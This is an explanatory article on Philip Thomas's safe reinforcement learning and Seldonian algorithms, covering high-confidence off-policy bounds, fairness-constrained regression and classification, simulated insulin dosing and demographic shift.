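# Philip S. Thomas's Seldonian algorithms for preventing undesirable machine behavior

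## Improving a policy without making it worse: the work up to 2015

Philip S. Thomas is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who designs learning algorithms that limit the probability of behavior their users have defined as undesirable. He and his collaborators call these algorithms Seldonian. The idea grew out of his doctoral work on a narrower problem, which was how to replace a decision-making system with a better one while keeping the chance of installing a worse one small. Thomas completed his doctorate at Amherst in 2015 under Andrew Barto, then did postdoctoral research with Emma Brunskill at Carnegie Mellon University. He is now an associate professor at Amherst and co-director of the Autonomous Learning Laboratory, which Barto founded.

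### Policies, histories and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its own decisions. For example, a website might choose between two advertisements each time a visitor opens a page. The system has some information about the visitor (the state) and shows one of the ads (the action). Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise. A history is the record of one visitor's pages, ads and clicks, in order. The return of a history is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less in some applications. Thomas rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1. The performance of a policy is its expected return, the average over all the histories it could produce.

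The obvious way to test whether a new policy performs better is to run it, but in advertising a bad guess costs money. Thomas's 2015 dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, considers a case with higher stakes, treating a sometimes fatal disease. Doctors already follow some policy, and their case records are its histories. An algorithm could search those records for a better treatment rule, but trying a worse one could kill patients. The dissertation therefore calls a reinforcement learning method safe only if it guarantees, with high confidence, that every change it makes to the policy is an improvement. The method has to rely on data that the old policy produced, and estimating a new policy's performance from such data is called off-policy evaluation.

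### Reweighting old histories

Old data can serve this purpose because the two policies produce overlapping sets of histories, only with different frequencies. Importance sampling corrects the frequencies. Write Pr(H | new) and Pr(H | old) for the probability of history H under each policy, and R(H) for its return. The performance of the new policy is

Σ Pr(H | new) · R(H) = Σ Pr(H | old) · [Pr(H | new) / Pr(H | old)] · R(H),

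with both sums running over all possible histories. The right-hand side only multiplies and divides by the same number, but it is now an average over histories from the old policy, with each return multiplied by the ratio in brackets. The mean of these weighted returns over the recorded histories is thus an unbiased estimate of how the new policy would do.

The ratio seems to call for a model of how visitors behave. It doesn't. The probability of a history is a product of two kinds of factors: the chance that visitors arrive and respond as they did, and the chance that the policy picked the ads it picked. Visitors respond to a given ad in the same way whichever policy chose it, so their factors cancel and leave

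weight of H = product over all steps t of new(aₜ | sₜ) / old(aₜ | sₜ),

where aₜ is the action and sₜ the state at step t. Anyone who knows the action probabilities of both policies can compute it.

Suppose the old policy shows ad B with probability 0.2 and ad A with probability 0.8, and the new policy reverses these probabilities. Each B in a recorded history multiplies the history's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each A multiplies it by 1/4. A ten-page history with B on every page has weight 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. The new policy would produce that history about 11% of the time, while the old one produces it about once in ten million. A log of one million histories will most likely contain no such history, and the estimate then leaves out about a tenth of what the new policy would do. If the log does contain one, that history alone can add about 1 to an average that should lie between 0 and 1.

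### What a guarantee costs in data

An estimate with that much scatter is no reason to deploy anything. The user needs a high-confidence bound: a number computed from the data that lies below the true performance with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses the failure probability δ. The classical tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and b that share the mean μ and have the sample mean X̄, it gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

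μ ≥ X̄ − b · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This holds for every distribution on that range and for every n, but the number of histories needed grows with the square of b. With δ = 0.05, keeping the subtracted margin to no more than 0.1 requires n = b² · ln(20) / (2 · 0.1²). If the new policy itself had produced the histories, b would be 1 and 150 histories would be enough. With weighted returns over the ten pages of the example, b is 4¹⁰ and n is about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, which a site with a million visitors a day would need roughly 450,000 years to collect.

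Student's t bound replaces the largest possible value by the scatter in the sample:

μ ≥ X̄ − (σ / √n) · t,

where σ is the sample standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, about 1.645 for δ = 0.05 and large n. In the example the weighted returns have a standard deviation of at most about 363, so a margin of 0.1 takes some 36 million histories. That is still a lot, but it is over four million times fewer. In exchange the user has to assume that the sample mean follows a normal distribution. The central limit theorem makes this nearly true once n is large enough, and how large depends on the tail of the distribution. Here most of the variance can come from the one history in ten million that shows B throughout, so a sample that looks big may still be far too small.

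### A bound for heavy tails

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, looked for a bound that makes no such assumption and still works with realistic amounts of data. Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh were both at Adobe Research, where choosing which advertisements to show was a current commercial problem.

They started from an inequality that Maurer and Pontil had published in 2009, which uses the sample variance and divides the range b by n instead of by √n. For the ten-page example this change alone brings the requirement down from 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to about 2.4 × 10⁸. Their own contribution removes b altogether. Weighted returns are never negative, and cutting off the upper tail of a distribution can only lower its mean. A lower bound on the mean of the truncated values is therefore also a lower bound on the mean of the original ones.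 So they replace each weighted return X by Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c and obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ Ȳ − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ),

where Ȳ and V are the sample mean and sample variance of the truncated values. (The theorem in the paper is more general and allows a different threshold for each history, which matters when the data come from several old policies.) A large c loosens the bound just as a large b does, while a small c throws away real return. The proof needs a threshold that does not depend on the data in the bound, so the method uses one twentieth of the histories to choose c and the other nineteen twentieths to compute the result.

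The test was a shortened version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. From 100,000 histories of at most 20 steps, the mean weighted return was 0.191. The largest weighted return in the sample was about 316, although the largest possible one was over a billion. The same data gave very different 95% lower bounds:

| Bound | What its width depends on | Lower bound |
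|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | largest possible value | −5,831,000 |
| Maurer and Pontil | sample variance and largest possible value | −129,703 |
| Anderson | whole sample, including its largest value | 0.055 |
| Truncated (new) | sample variance and threshold c | 0.154 |

Returns cannot be negative, so the Hoeffding lower bound and the Maurer and Pontil lower bound, both below zero, provide no information. Anderson's bound does reasonably well but is valid only if all the data came from a single old policy.

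For a more realistic case, Thomas and colleagues built a simulator from the web traffic of a Fortune 50 company. It described each visitor by 31 numbers and offered two classes of advertisement over 20 steps. Under the old policy, visitors clicked on only about 0.38% of steps, so most histories contained no reward. The old policy's expected return was about 0.0765 clicks per visitor, and the new one's was about 0.086. With two million histories the truncated bound was 0.077, just enough to declare an improvement at 95% confidence, and with five million it reached 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day can practically collect two million histories, but a hospital has no hope of doing so.

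The lower bound also remains valid when the new policy would take an action that the old policy never takes. The old data contain no record of what follows from that action, but the paper proves that the estimate then errs on the low side.

### Searching for the policy as well

A learning algorithm has to find a policy as well as bound its performance. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), their second paper that year, adds this search. But testing several policies on the same data weakens the guarantee. If an algorithm tests two policies, and each test passes a bad policy with probability at most δ, the chance that at least one bad policy passes can be as high as 2δ. A search that tested thousands of policies this way would lose the guarantee.

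The remedy is to run only one test, on data that the search did not use. The algorithm puts one fifth of the histories in a training set and keeps the rest for testing. Candidate selection uses the training set to pick a single policy. For each policy it considers, it predicts the lower bound that the later test will produce. If the prediction reaches the user's baseline (normally the current policy's performance), the policy's score is its estimated performance. Otherwise, the score is the predicted bound. This scoring favors policies that are likely to pass and, among those, the ones with the highest estimated performance. The safety test then computes the actual bound from the held-out histories. If the bound reaches the baseline, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns No Solution Found (NSF). The probability that it returns a policy worse than the baseline is therefore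 at most δ.

An algorithm that always returned NSF would also satisfy this guarantee, so an algorithm's usefulness depends on how often it finds a solution. With little data, the search tends to overfit, picking a policy that does well on the training set and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues counter this by letting the candidate move only part of the way from the old policy to a new one. They use cross-validation (repeated trial splits of the training data) to choose how far. This smaller change also shrinks the weights. In the ten-page example, a policy that goes halfway and shows B with probability 0.5 has a largest weight of about 9,500 instead of a million.

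The algorithm can use the truncated bound, the t bound or a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times with replacement and estimates the uncertainty of the mean from the spread of those samples. The paper calls the version with the truncated bound "safe" and the other two "semi-safe", because they rely on a reasonable but strictly false assumption. (Thomas later renamed this weaker class quasi-Seldonian.) In a test on artificial heavy-tailed data, with 100,000 trials at each sample size and a permitted error rate of 5%, the truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t bound was too conservative on small samples, but its error rate approached 5% on large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. In a longer run of the same test in Thomas's dissertation, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%, which an exact bound would not allow.

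On mountain car, the exact version found improvements from 900 histories, or from 400 with cross-validation. The bootstrap version found them from as few as 50. The paper also reports results on a small gridworld, in which an agent crosses a four-by-four board, and a marketing simulator based on data from a different company. These experiments used an incremental version called Daedalus, which deploys each policy that passes, collects new histories with it and searches again. The share of policies that the algorithm wrongly declared safe was zero in the gridworld and in marketing and below 0.6% on mountain car, against the permitted 5%. The marketing figure is the least reliable because it comes from only ten runs.

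Repeating the procedure weakens the guarantee. The paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds is at most 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05 the corrected limit reaches 1 after twenty rounds, so a long deployment requires a much smaller δ. The variant in the experiments also reused old test data in later rounds. This saves a great deal of data, but after the first change of policy even the exact bound is no longer strictly valid. All of the guarantees also require the environment to stay as it was when the old policy collected its histories.

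### Where the data problem stands

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) also found a trade-off between rigor and data in *Bootstrapping with Models*. They judged that exact bounds need too much data to be practical in fields such as robotics, and that the bootstrap needs about a tenth as much. They recommended the exact method where safety must be strictly guaranteed and enough data exist. Their own method added a learned model of the environment to the bootstrap, which gave even tighter bounds but risked systematic error if the model was wrong. They also pointed out that importance sampling cannot be used when nobody knows the old policy's probabilities, as with doctors' treatment decisions.

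The field has since produced many alternatives. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 2025, sorts the

 methods for computing confidence intervals into four families: those that learn a model of the environment, those that learn the value of each state and action directly, importance sampling, and "doubly robust" methods that combine importance sampling with learned values. Nearly all of them, as *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* notes, take the new policy as known in advance, and intervals become especially hard to construct when the same data must also determine the policy. Thomas's held-out test avoids that difficulty by fixing the candidate first, though it pays for this with the data it sets aside.

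Relevant histories are still scarce despite this work. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) tried to ease the shortage with synthetic histories from generative models. One of their tests used hospital records of patients who received potassium. They used the patients on lower doses to estimate how well a higher-dose policy would do, then checked the estimate against patients who had actually received higher doses. The true value was 0.746. Ordinary importance sampling gave a 95% interval from 0.31 to 1.50. Adding synthetic histories without correction shrank the interval to between 0.711 and 0.719, which missed the true value. Their corrected method gave an interval that contained it, but that interval ran from 0.29 to 1.48, exactly as wide as the one from importance sampling alone. A safety test with a lower limit near 0.3 for a policy worth 0.746 would reject many real improvements.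 In a sepsis simulator, where the generative model was better, the corrected method narrowed the interval to a width of 1.19, compared with 1.48 for importance sampling with a bootstrap.

### The one failure these methods catch

The 2015 work has another limit that better bounds would not fix. The safety test compares expected returns, so it can detect only a drop in the quantity the algorithm is trying to raise. An advertising policy that wins more clicks with misleading ads would pass. Thomas raised this problem in his dissertation, asking how to ensure that a policy that is "improved" by the formal measure does not behave less desirably, but he left it outside the scope of his methods. Four years later, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues described the earlier algorithms as restricted to a single definition of undesirable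 behavior, a decrease in the primary objective. That makes them unsuitable where a policy can cause more harm while improving the objective. A rule for dosing insulin, for instance, may improve blood sugar on average and still make dangerously low blood sugar more common.

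## The Seldonian framework, 2016 to 2019

Removing that restriction took several years. Thomas conceived the idea with early guidance from Barto, formalized it with Brunskill, and submitted a paper to *Science* in November 2016. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) gave the first public account, and the *Science* paper followed in November 2019. Both versions let the user define what counts as undesirable and extend the approach from reinforcement learning to other kinds of machine learning, including fitting a straight line to data.

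### Unfair predictions from an ordinary method

Their main example fits a straight line to data. An employer wants to predict job applicants' aptitude from a score for the quality of their résumés. The applicants belong to two equally large groups. Aptitude averages +1 in group A and −1 in group B, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. An applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The employer fits the line to records of 1,000 past applicants by least squares, which minimizes the mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and truth).

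Because the scores are noisy, an extreme score is partly luck, and least squares pulls every prediction toward the overall average of 0. The best linear prediction is 2/3 of the résumé score. Members of group A score 1 on average and get an average prediction of 2/3, which is 1/3 too low. Members of group B score −1 on average and get an average prediction of −2/3, which is 1/3 too high. The gap between the average errors is −1/3 − 1/3, or about −0.67, which is large on a scale where most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. Thomas and colleagues object to errors that favor one group on average, not to higher predictions for group A, whose members do have higher aptitudes.

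The gap comes from the objective itself, which is to minimize mean squared error. Closing the gap completely means using each score unchanged as the prediction, and that raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 1. The usual explanations don't apply, since the groups are the same size, the records are accurate, and the line takes no account of an applicant's group. More data would not help, because the gap is −0.67 even with an infinite sample. The supplement to the *Science* paper describes the line as the best predictor of any shape, which isn't quite true, but the best curve still leaves a gap of about 0.65. Fitting a separate line to each group would work with enough data, but the employer would then have to know every new applicant's group.

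### Why the existing remedies were not enough

One remedy is a hard constraint that forbids every line with a gap larger than, say, 0.1, but the employer cannot be sure which lines those are, because the gap depends on the whole population of applicants and the employer has seen only a sample. Thomas and colleagues accept hard constraints where the user knows the system in detail, as when control engineers keep a machine out of states they have marked as unsafe.

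Another is to allow any line but add a penalty, so that the algorithm minimizes

mean squared error + λ · |d|,

where d is the gap and λ sets how much it counts. In their simulations λ had to reach about 4.9 before the average gap fell to 0.1. In the 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues consider a user who is off by a factor of two. Half the right value leaves a gap well above 0.1, and double the value makes the predictions needlessly inaccurate. They could find 4.9 only because they had invented the applicants and could generate as many as they liked. The number also means little by itself. For the penalty exactly as written above, a direct calculation gives about 0.85, so the simulations presumably used some other form of it.

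Multi-objective methods treat accuracy and fairness as separate goals and compute the solutions where neither can improve without worsening the other. The user then has to pick one of these solutions, which amounts to picking λ.

A Seldonian algorithm also needs a number from the user, the largest tolerable gap ε. Unlike λ, ε is in the same units as the predictions, so an employer can choose 0.1 without analyzing any data. No choice of λ offers protection when data are scarce, because a line with no gap in the sample can have a large one among future applicants.

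Penalties and multiple objectives are still useful where no single goal takes priority. Thomas and colleagues suggest combining them with strict constraints in insulin dosing. A constraint would guard against dangerously low blood sugar, while the algorithm could trade off good average blood sugar against the milder long-term effects of high insulin. One of their regression algorithms also combines a constraint with a penalty on the gap. If the user picks a bad λ, the algorithm may return an inaccurate line or none at all, but it still limits the probability of a large gap.

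### A search over algorithms

Machine learning researchers normally start by defining the algorithm's goal as finding the solution θ (a line, a policy, a neural network) that maximizes some objective f(θ). The probability that a particular line is safe is always 0 or 1, because its gap is either above 0.1 or not, so it makes little sense to add a requirement that θ be safe with probability 0.95. Requiring 95% confidence that θ is safe, given the data, is worse, because some of the thousands of unsafe lines will look safe by chance, and a search for the best line that looks safe may well return one of them.

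The solution was to put the probability into the training data. Let D be the data, which are random because a different sample of applicants could have turned up, and let a be the algorithm. Then a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and it is random too. The designer's task is the Seldonian optimization problem:

maximize f(a) over the algorithms a under consideration,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

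Each gᵢ defines one kind of undesirable behavior and is above zero when that behavior is present, and δᵢ is the permitted probability of failure. For the résumés, g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1. The objective f now rates whole algorithms, for instance by the average accuracy of the lines they return. Each constraint has its own δ, so with two constraints at δ = 0.05, at least one could fail in up to 10% of cases. A user who needs both to hold at once can combine them into a single g.

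Finding the best algorithm in this sense is usually intractable. Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies the constraints, and require only that it be designed to do well on f.

In their framework, the designer writes down the goal in the form above, builds an interface through which users can state their own g and δ, and creates an algorithm that satisfies the constraints for every g the interface allows. The last step is intentionally harder than ordinary algorithm design. In UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, the group argues that when a system misbehaves, researchers should ask how a different algorithm could have let the user prevent it, instead of asking what the user did wrong. The designer, who knows statistics, has to guarantee the constraints in advance. The user, who may be a doctor or a personnel manager, has to say what to avoid and how much risk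 of it is acceptable. If the user chooses g badly, the guarantee is still valid but may not cover the behavior the user wanted to avoid.

The Seldonian framework is named after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, the first of which forbids them to harm a human. As Thomas explains in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, the laws require certainty, and robots that can never be certain become unable to act. Seldon solves this by reasoning about safety in terms of probability.

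### How users define undesirable behavior

Users generally don't know the value of g for any solution, so an interface has to work without it. The simplest kind lets the user supply a formula that turns data into unbiased estimates of g. For the résumés, the algorithm can pair each applicant from group A with one from group B and subtract one prediction error from the other. The average over all pairs estimates the gap d. To limit the absolute value of d, the algorithm checks separately that d is at most 0.1 and at least −0.1, using half of δ for each check.

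A second interface needs no formula. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* describes how a user can label each outcome 1 if it is undesirable and 0 if it isn't. Subtracting the labels under the current solution from those under the new one gives

g(θ) = Pr(undesirable outcome | θ) − Pr(undesirable outcome | current solution),

and the constraint then limits the probability of switching to something that makes bad outcomes more common. A doctor can recognize a dangerous low in a record of blood sugar without knowing which pump settings cause it. When the solution is a policy, the algorithm estimates the first probability by importance sampling, as in the 2015 work.

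Stephen Giguere, a co-author of the *Science* paper, designed a third interface, in which the user types an expression such as

|error for men − error for women| − 1.

The algorithm computes a confidence interval for each quantity in the expression and carries the intervals through the arithmetic. Suppose the error for men lies between 2.0 and 2.4 and the error for women between 1.8 and 2.1. The difference is between −0.1 and 0.6, its absolute value is at most 0.6, and g is at most −0.4, so the solution passes. The intervals have to hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, which makes each of them wider, but this method lets users constrain ratios and other quantities for which no unbiased estimate exists. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm for one-step decisions that also lets users construct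 their own definitions of fairness.

### Selecting and testing a candidate

Many different algorithms can be Seldonian. The basic design in UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* keeps the candidate selection and safety test from 2015 but replaces the lower bound on performance with an upper bound on g. The algorithm selects a candidate θc from one part of the data, D₁, and tests it on the rest, D₂. It returns θc only if the upper bound on every gᵢ(θc) is at or below zero, and otherwise returns No Solution Found (NSF).

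Candidate selection predicts the result of the test by computing the same bound from D₁, but with the sample size of D₂. Overfitting tends to make these predictions too optimistic, so the algorithm doubles the predicted margin. The designers call this a hack and have no theoretical reason for choosing two over another factor.

Candidate selection can use heuristics because the safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidate is chosen. Once the algorithm has used D₁ to choose θc, θc is fixed, and D₂ is a fresh sample. If g(θc) ≤ 0, the candidate is safe, so the algorithm may either return it or reject it. If g(θc) > 0, the algorithm can return θc only when the upper bound is at or below zero, and therefore below the true value. A valid bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ. This is true for every possible θc, so it is true on average over all the candidates that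 D₁ might produce. The guarantee would hold even if a neural network proposed the candidate, a person guessed it, or an adversary picked the worst one available.

As in the 2015 work, the argument fails if the search has access to the test data. The same problem arises if a user gets NSF, adjusts something and tries again with the same D₂, so the next safety test needs new data.

For policies, the proof also depends on the bounds from off-policy evaluation. According to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research*, a 2022 paper provides a machine-checked proof of some of these safety components.

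### A safety test in numbers

Suppose the user has set δ = 0.05 and the estimates of g from the held-out data lie between −1 and 1, with a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The candidate looks safe, but only just. Whether it passes depends on the amount of data and on the choice between the two bounds from the 2015 work, Student's t and Hoeffding's inequality, here as upper bounds:

| Held-out samples | t bound on g | Result | Hoeffding bound on g | Result |
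|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +0.011 | NSF | +0.092 | NSF |
| 1,600 | −0.009 | returned | +0.031 | NSF |
| 6,700 | −0.020 | returned | just below 0 | returned |

The candidate needs about 750 samples to pass with the t bound and nearly nine times as many with Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the observed standard deviation.

An algorithm that uses Hoeffding's inequality is Seldonian, while one that uses the t bound is only quasi-Seldonian, because the t bound assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues defend this compromise by noting that medical researchers rely on the same approximation in high-risk studies, but they insist that designers state such assumptions openly. A designer also can't make a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian by declaring it fit only for exactly normal data, because real data are never exactly normal. In the résumé example, the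 t version needed about 10,000 applicants to return a line more than half the time, and the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000.

Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C*, a guide to software for building these algorithms, includes a small example in which the constraint conflicts with the objective. The data are 1,000 points scattered around a line, and the best fit has a mean squared error of about 1. The user asks for the smallest possible error but also requires that it be at least 1.25 and at most 2.0, each with 90% probability. The program returns a much flatter line than the best fit, with an error of 1.61 on the held-out data. The safety test puts the error on future data between 1.49 and 1.73. The lower limit would not be useful in practice, but it shows that the algorithm produces a less accurate fit when a constraint requires it.

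### What the probability refers to

The condition Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ limits how often the algorithm violates the constraint when it is trained repeatedly on new samples of data. Suppose a hundred employers each collected their own records from the same population and ran the same algorithm with δ = 0.05. On average, at most five of them would get a line whose gap exceeds 0.1.

The 95% guarantee covers all hundred runs, including those that return No Solution Found (NSF). If 90 employers got NSF and ten got a line, five of those ten lines could be unfair without breaching the guarantee. A user who receives a solution therefore can't conclude that it is safe with 95% probability.

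The function g is also usually an average over many cases. In Thomas and colleagues' example of a network that classifies tumors, the user defines g to be at or below zero only if the probability of calling a malignant tumor benign is at most 0.1%. The 0.1% limits how often a satisfactory network makes this mistake, while δ limits the chance that training produces an unsatisfactory network. A network that meets the constraint may therefore still miss one malignant tumor in a thousand. Similarly, an insulin policy can keep the average prevalence of low blood sugar from rising and still cause a dangerous low on a particular day, and a line with no gap between the groups can badly underrate an individual applicant.

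### When the answer is No Solution Found

No Solution Found (NSF) counts as safe by definition, with g(NSF) ≤ 0. An algorithm that always returns NSF is therefore Seldonian, so the designer has to choose an objective f that gives such an algorithm a low rating. The 2017 preprint reverses the inequality, which would make every NSF a violation.

A more useful algorithm can return No Solution Found (NSF) because it has too little data or because the user's requirements can't all be met. For example, an employer might want both the average prediction and the average error to be about the same for the two groups. The groups' average aptitudes differ by 2, so if their average errors match, their average predictions must differ by 2, and no line can satisfy both requirements. NSF is then the right answer, but the basic algorithm doesn't explain why it returned NSF, so the user can't tell whether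 collecting more data would help.

Giguere (2021), in *Safe and Practical Machine Learning*, describes NSF as a safe default. That is accurate when the user can keep using an existing, acceptable way of making decisions, such as a doctor's current insulin settings. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not be viable when someone has to make a decision and has no such alternative.

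## What the experiments showed and which assumptions were relaxed, 2019 to 2023

The experiments in the 2019 *Science* paper had to show that Seldonian algorithms can find good solutions with realistic amounts of data, instead of just returning No Solution Found (NSF). Thomas and colleagues built one algorithm each for regression, classification and reinforcement learning as proofs of principle. Later papers from the group removed some of the algorithms' assumptions, such as the assumption that the population never changes.

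### Predicting students' grades

The first two experiments used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. Each record contained a student's sex, scores on nine entrance exams and average grade over the first three semesters, on a four-point scale. The task was to predict the grade from the exam scores, as a university might do when screening applicants. As in the résumé example, the undesirable behavior was a gap in average error, here between men and women. The limit on the gap was 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05.

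Least squares, a small neural network and a random forest all overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28. Three variants of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm had gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01 and never returned NSF, but their mean squared error was slightly higher.

Penalizing the gap could also work, but only with the right weight λ. The gap was still 0.26 with λ = 0.1 but fell to 0.04 with λ = 1. The résumé example needed a λ of about 4.9, so a value that works on one dataset does not reliably work on another.

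These figures come from leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each algorithm predicts each student's grade after training on all the other students. Any two of the 43,303 training sets have 43,301 students in common. The algorithm closed the gap on this dataset, but with training sets this similar, the runs can't measure how often it would fail on fresh samples, which is what δ limits.

### Five definitions of fairness

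The classification experiment did measure failure rates. The algorithm had to predict whether a student's average grade would be 3.0 or higher, under five definitions of fairness from the research literature:

| Definition | What has to be similar for men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | share predicted to get high grades | smaller share at least 80% of the larger |
| Demographic parity | share predicted to get high grades | difference of 0.15 |
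| Equal opportunity | share of high-grade students predicted to get low grades | difference of 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | share of low-grade students predicted to get high grades | difference of 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | both of these error rates | tolerance of 0.35 |

For each definition and sample size, Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials with randomly drawn training sets and checked the resulting classifiers on a larger set of other students. The failure rates of the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian versions stayed below 5% throughout. Standard classifiers, trained without regard to fairness, typically broke the limits at every sample size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two leading methods for fair classification, often returned unfair classifiers when trained on little data, even under definitions they were designed for.

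UMass Amherst's summary of the experiment calls the rival methods' behavior "wildly unfair" under at least one definition, but the comparison was uneven. The available Fairlearn code covered only two of the five definitions, so it enforced equalized odds instead for the other three. Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact. Each method's failures under the definitions it supported are therefore more informative than its other failures.

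The Seldonian algorithms' failure rates were low partly because returning NSF ("No Solution Found") counts as safe. With small samples, the algorithms sometimes returned few classifiers, or less accurate ones. With enough data, they consistently returned fair classifiers about as accurate as the best alternatives, which were often unfair. Some of the fairness limits were also loose. A classifier that predicts high grades for 55% of men and 40% of women just meets the demographic parity limit.

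### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

People with type 1 diabetes use a bolus calculator to work out how much insulin to inject before a meal. The calculator in the third experiment used the formula

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR,

where CF and CR are settings that have to suit the individual. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates, lowering CR from 10 to 8.5 adds about one unit of insulin. For the simulated patient in the main experiment, a CR of about 10 was close to ideal, while 8.5 caused frequent episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

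The patient came from a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for pre-clinical animal trials. Each simulated day had three meals of random size at random times. The experiment assumed that a doctor had narrowed CR to between 8.5 and 11 and CF to between 10 and 15. The calculator drew new settings from these ranges every day, and each day's blood sugar readings formed one history. The algorithm could then keep the original ranges or switch to one of 27 smaller regions within them, each a quarter of the original size.

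The objective penalized every departure from the target of 108 mg/dL, with double weight on low readings. The constraint applied only to readings below the target. It squared each shortfall, so that dangerous lows counted far more than mild ones, and required the average squared shortfall to be no higher than under the original ranges.

With only 27 options, the algorithm could test them all on the same data instead of selecting one candidate and holding back data to test it. It made each test stricter by dividing δ = 0.05 by 28 (27 options and the baseline). The importance weights also caused few problems, because the calculator drew its settings once a day, so each weight was a single ratio rather than the product of ten in the ten-page advertising example. For these uniform ranges, the basic estimate was the average over the days whose settings fell in the smaller region, about a quarter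 of all days.

Thomas and colleagues compared this Seldonian algorithm with one that had the same options but no constraint. The unconstrained algorithm always changed the settings, and with little data it often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low readings. The Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar more common in 200 trials. It first found improvements with about a month of data, found them frequently from about 75 days, and always found one by about 180 days (given as five months in the paper). The unconstrained algorithm also needed about 75 days to become safe in 95% of trials, so the guarantee caused little delay.

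The algorithm had no failures in 200 trials, so its true failure rate is probably below about 1.5%. This result depended partly on a second, deliberately inaccurate simulator, which reduced the variance of the estimates. Without that simulator, the algorithm failed more often, though still in well under 5% of trials.

The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because it uses the t bound, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. After one month, a quarter of the data covers only seven or eight days, and an average over so few days may be far from normally distributed.

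The constraint also compares new settings only with the doctor's original ranges, not with a medical standard of safety, so if those ranges cause frequent lows, a region that causes slightly fewer will pass. The guarantee doesn't cover data collection, when the calculator tries settings from the whole range, including those near a CR of 8.5. Some variation is unavoidable because the algorithm can't evaluate settings that nobody has tried.

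In the main experiment, the patient spent more time with high blood sugar, which the constraint allowed. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, all 27 options either violated the constraint or did worse on the objective, and the algorithm correctly returned NSF in all 32 trials. They repeated the experiments on ten simulated adults, and the failure rates again appeared to be well below 5%. But these runs also had only 32 trials each, and even no failures in 32 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

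Thomas and colleagues say they do not intend the algorithm for direct clinical use. A clinical version would probably have to account for physical activity and for insulin still active from earlier injections, and they recommend more realistic simulations before any trial.

### One decision per person

RobinHood, the algorithm that Metevier and colleagues presented in 2019, lets users set fairness constraints for contextual bandits, which are problems with one decision per person and feedback only on the option chosen. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, whereas every record in the grade data contains the right answer.

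Researchers tested the bandit algorithm RobinHood on loan approvals, on predictions of reoffending and in a user study of online tutorials. *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* describes the aim of the tutorial study as improving students' overall performance without benefiting the majority at the expense of a protected minority. In all three applications, RobinHood found policies that met the fairness constraints and performed about as well as those of other bandit algorithms.

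A reviewer of Metevier and colleagues' paper objected to the word "fair" because the algorithm guarantees that a model has certain statistical properties, and fairness metrics are only examples of these. The objection also applies to the grade experiments. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's search method and strict guarantee make it hard to scale to large datasets with many variables, and might severely reduce its performance.

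### When the population changes

The guarantees so far assume that future cases come from the same population as the training data. Suppose the false negative rates for men and women differ by 2 percentage points among younger applicants and by 12 among older ones, and the user allows a difference of at most 5. If a fifth of the men and a fifth of the women are older, the overall difference is 4 points and the classifier passes. If the older share of each group grows to half, the same classifier has a difference of 7 points.

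*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Shifty algorithms for this problem. If the user knows the new proportions, Shifty reweights the data to match them. If the user can only give a range for each proportion, the safety test must pass for the least favorable mix within those ranges. Both versions assume that the people within each group remain statistically the same.

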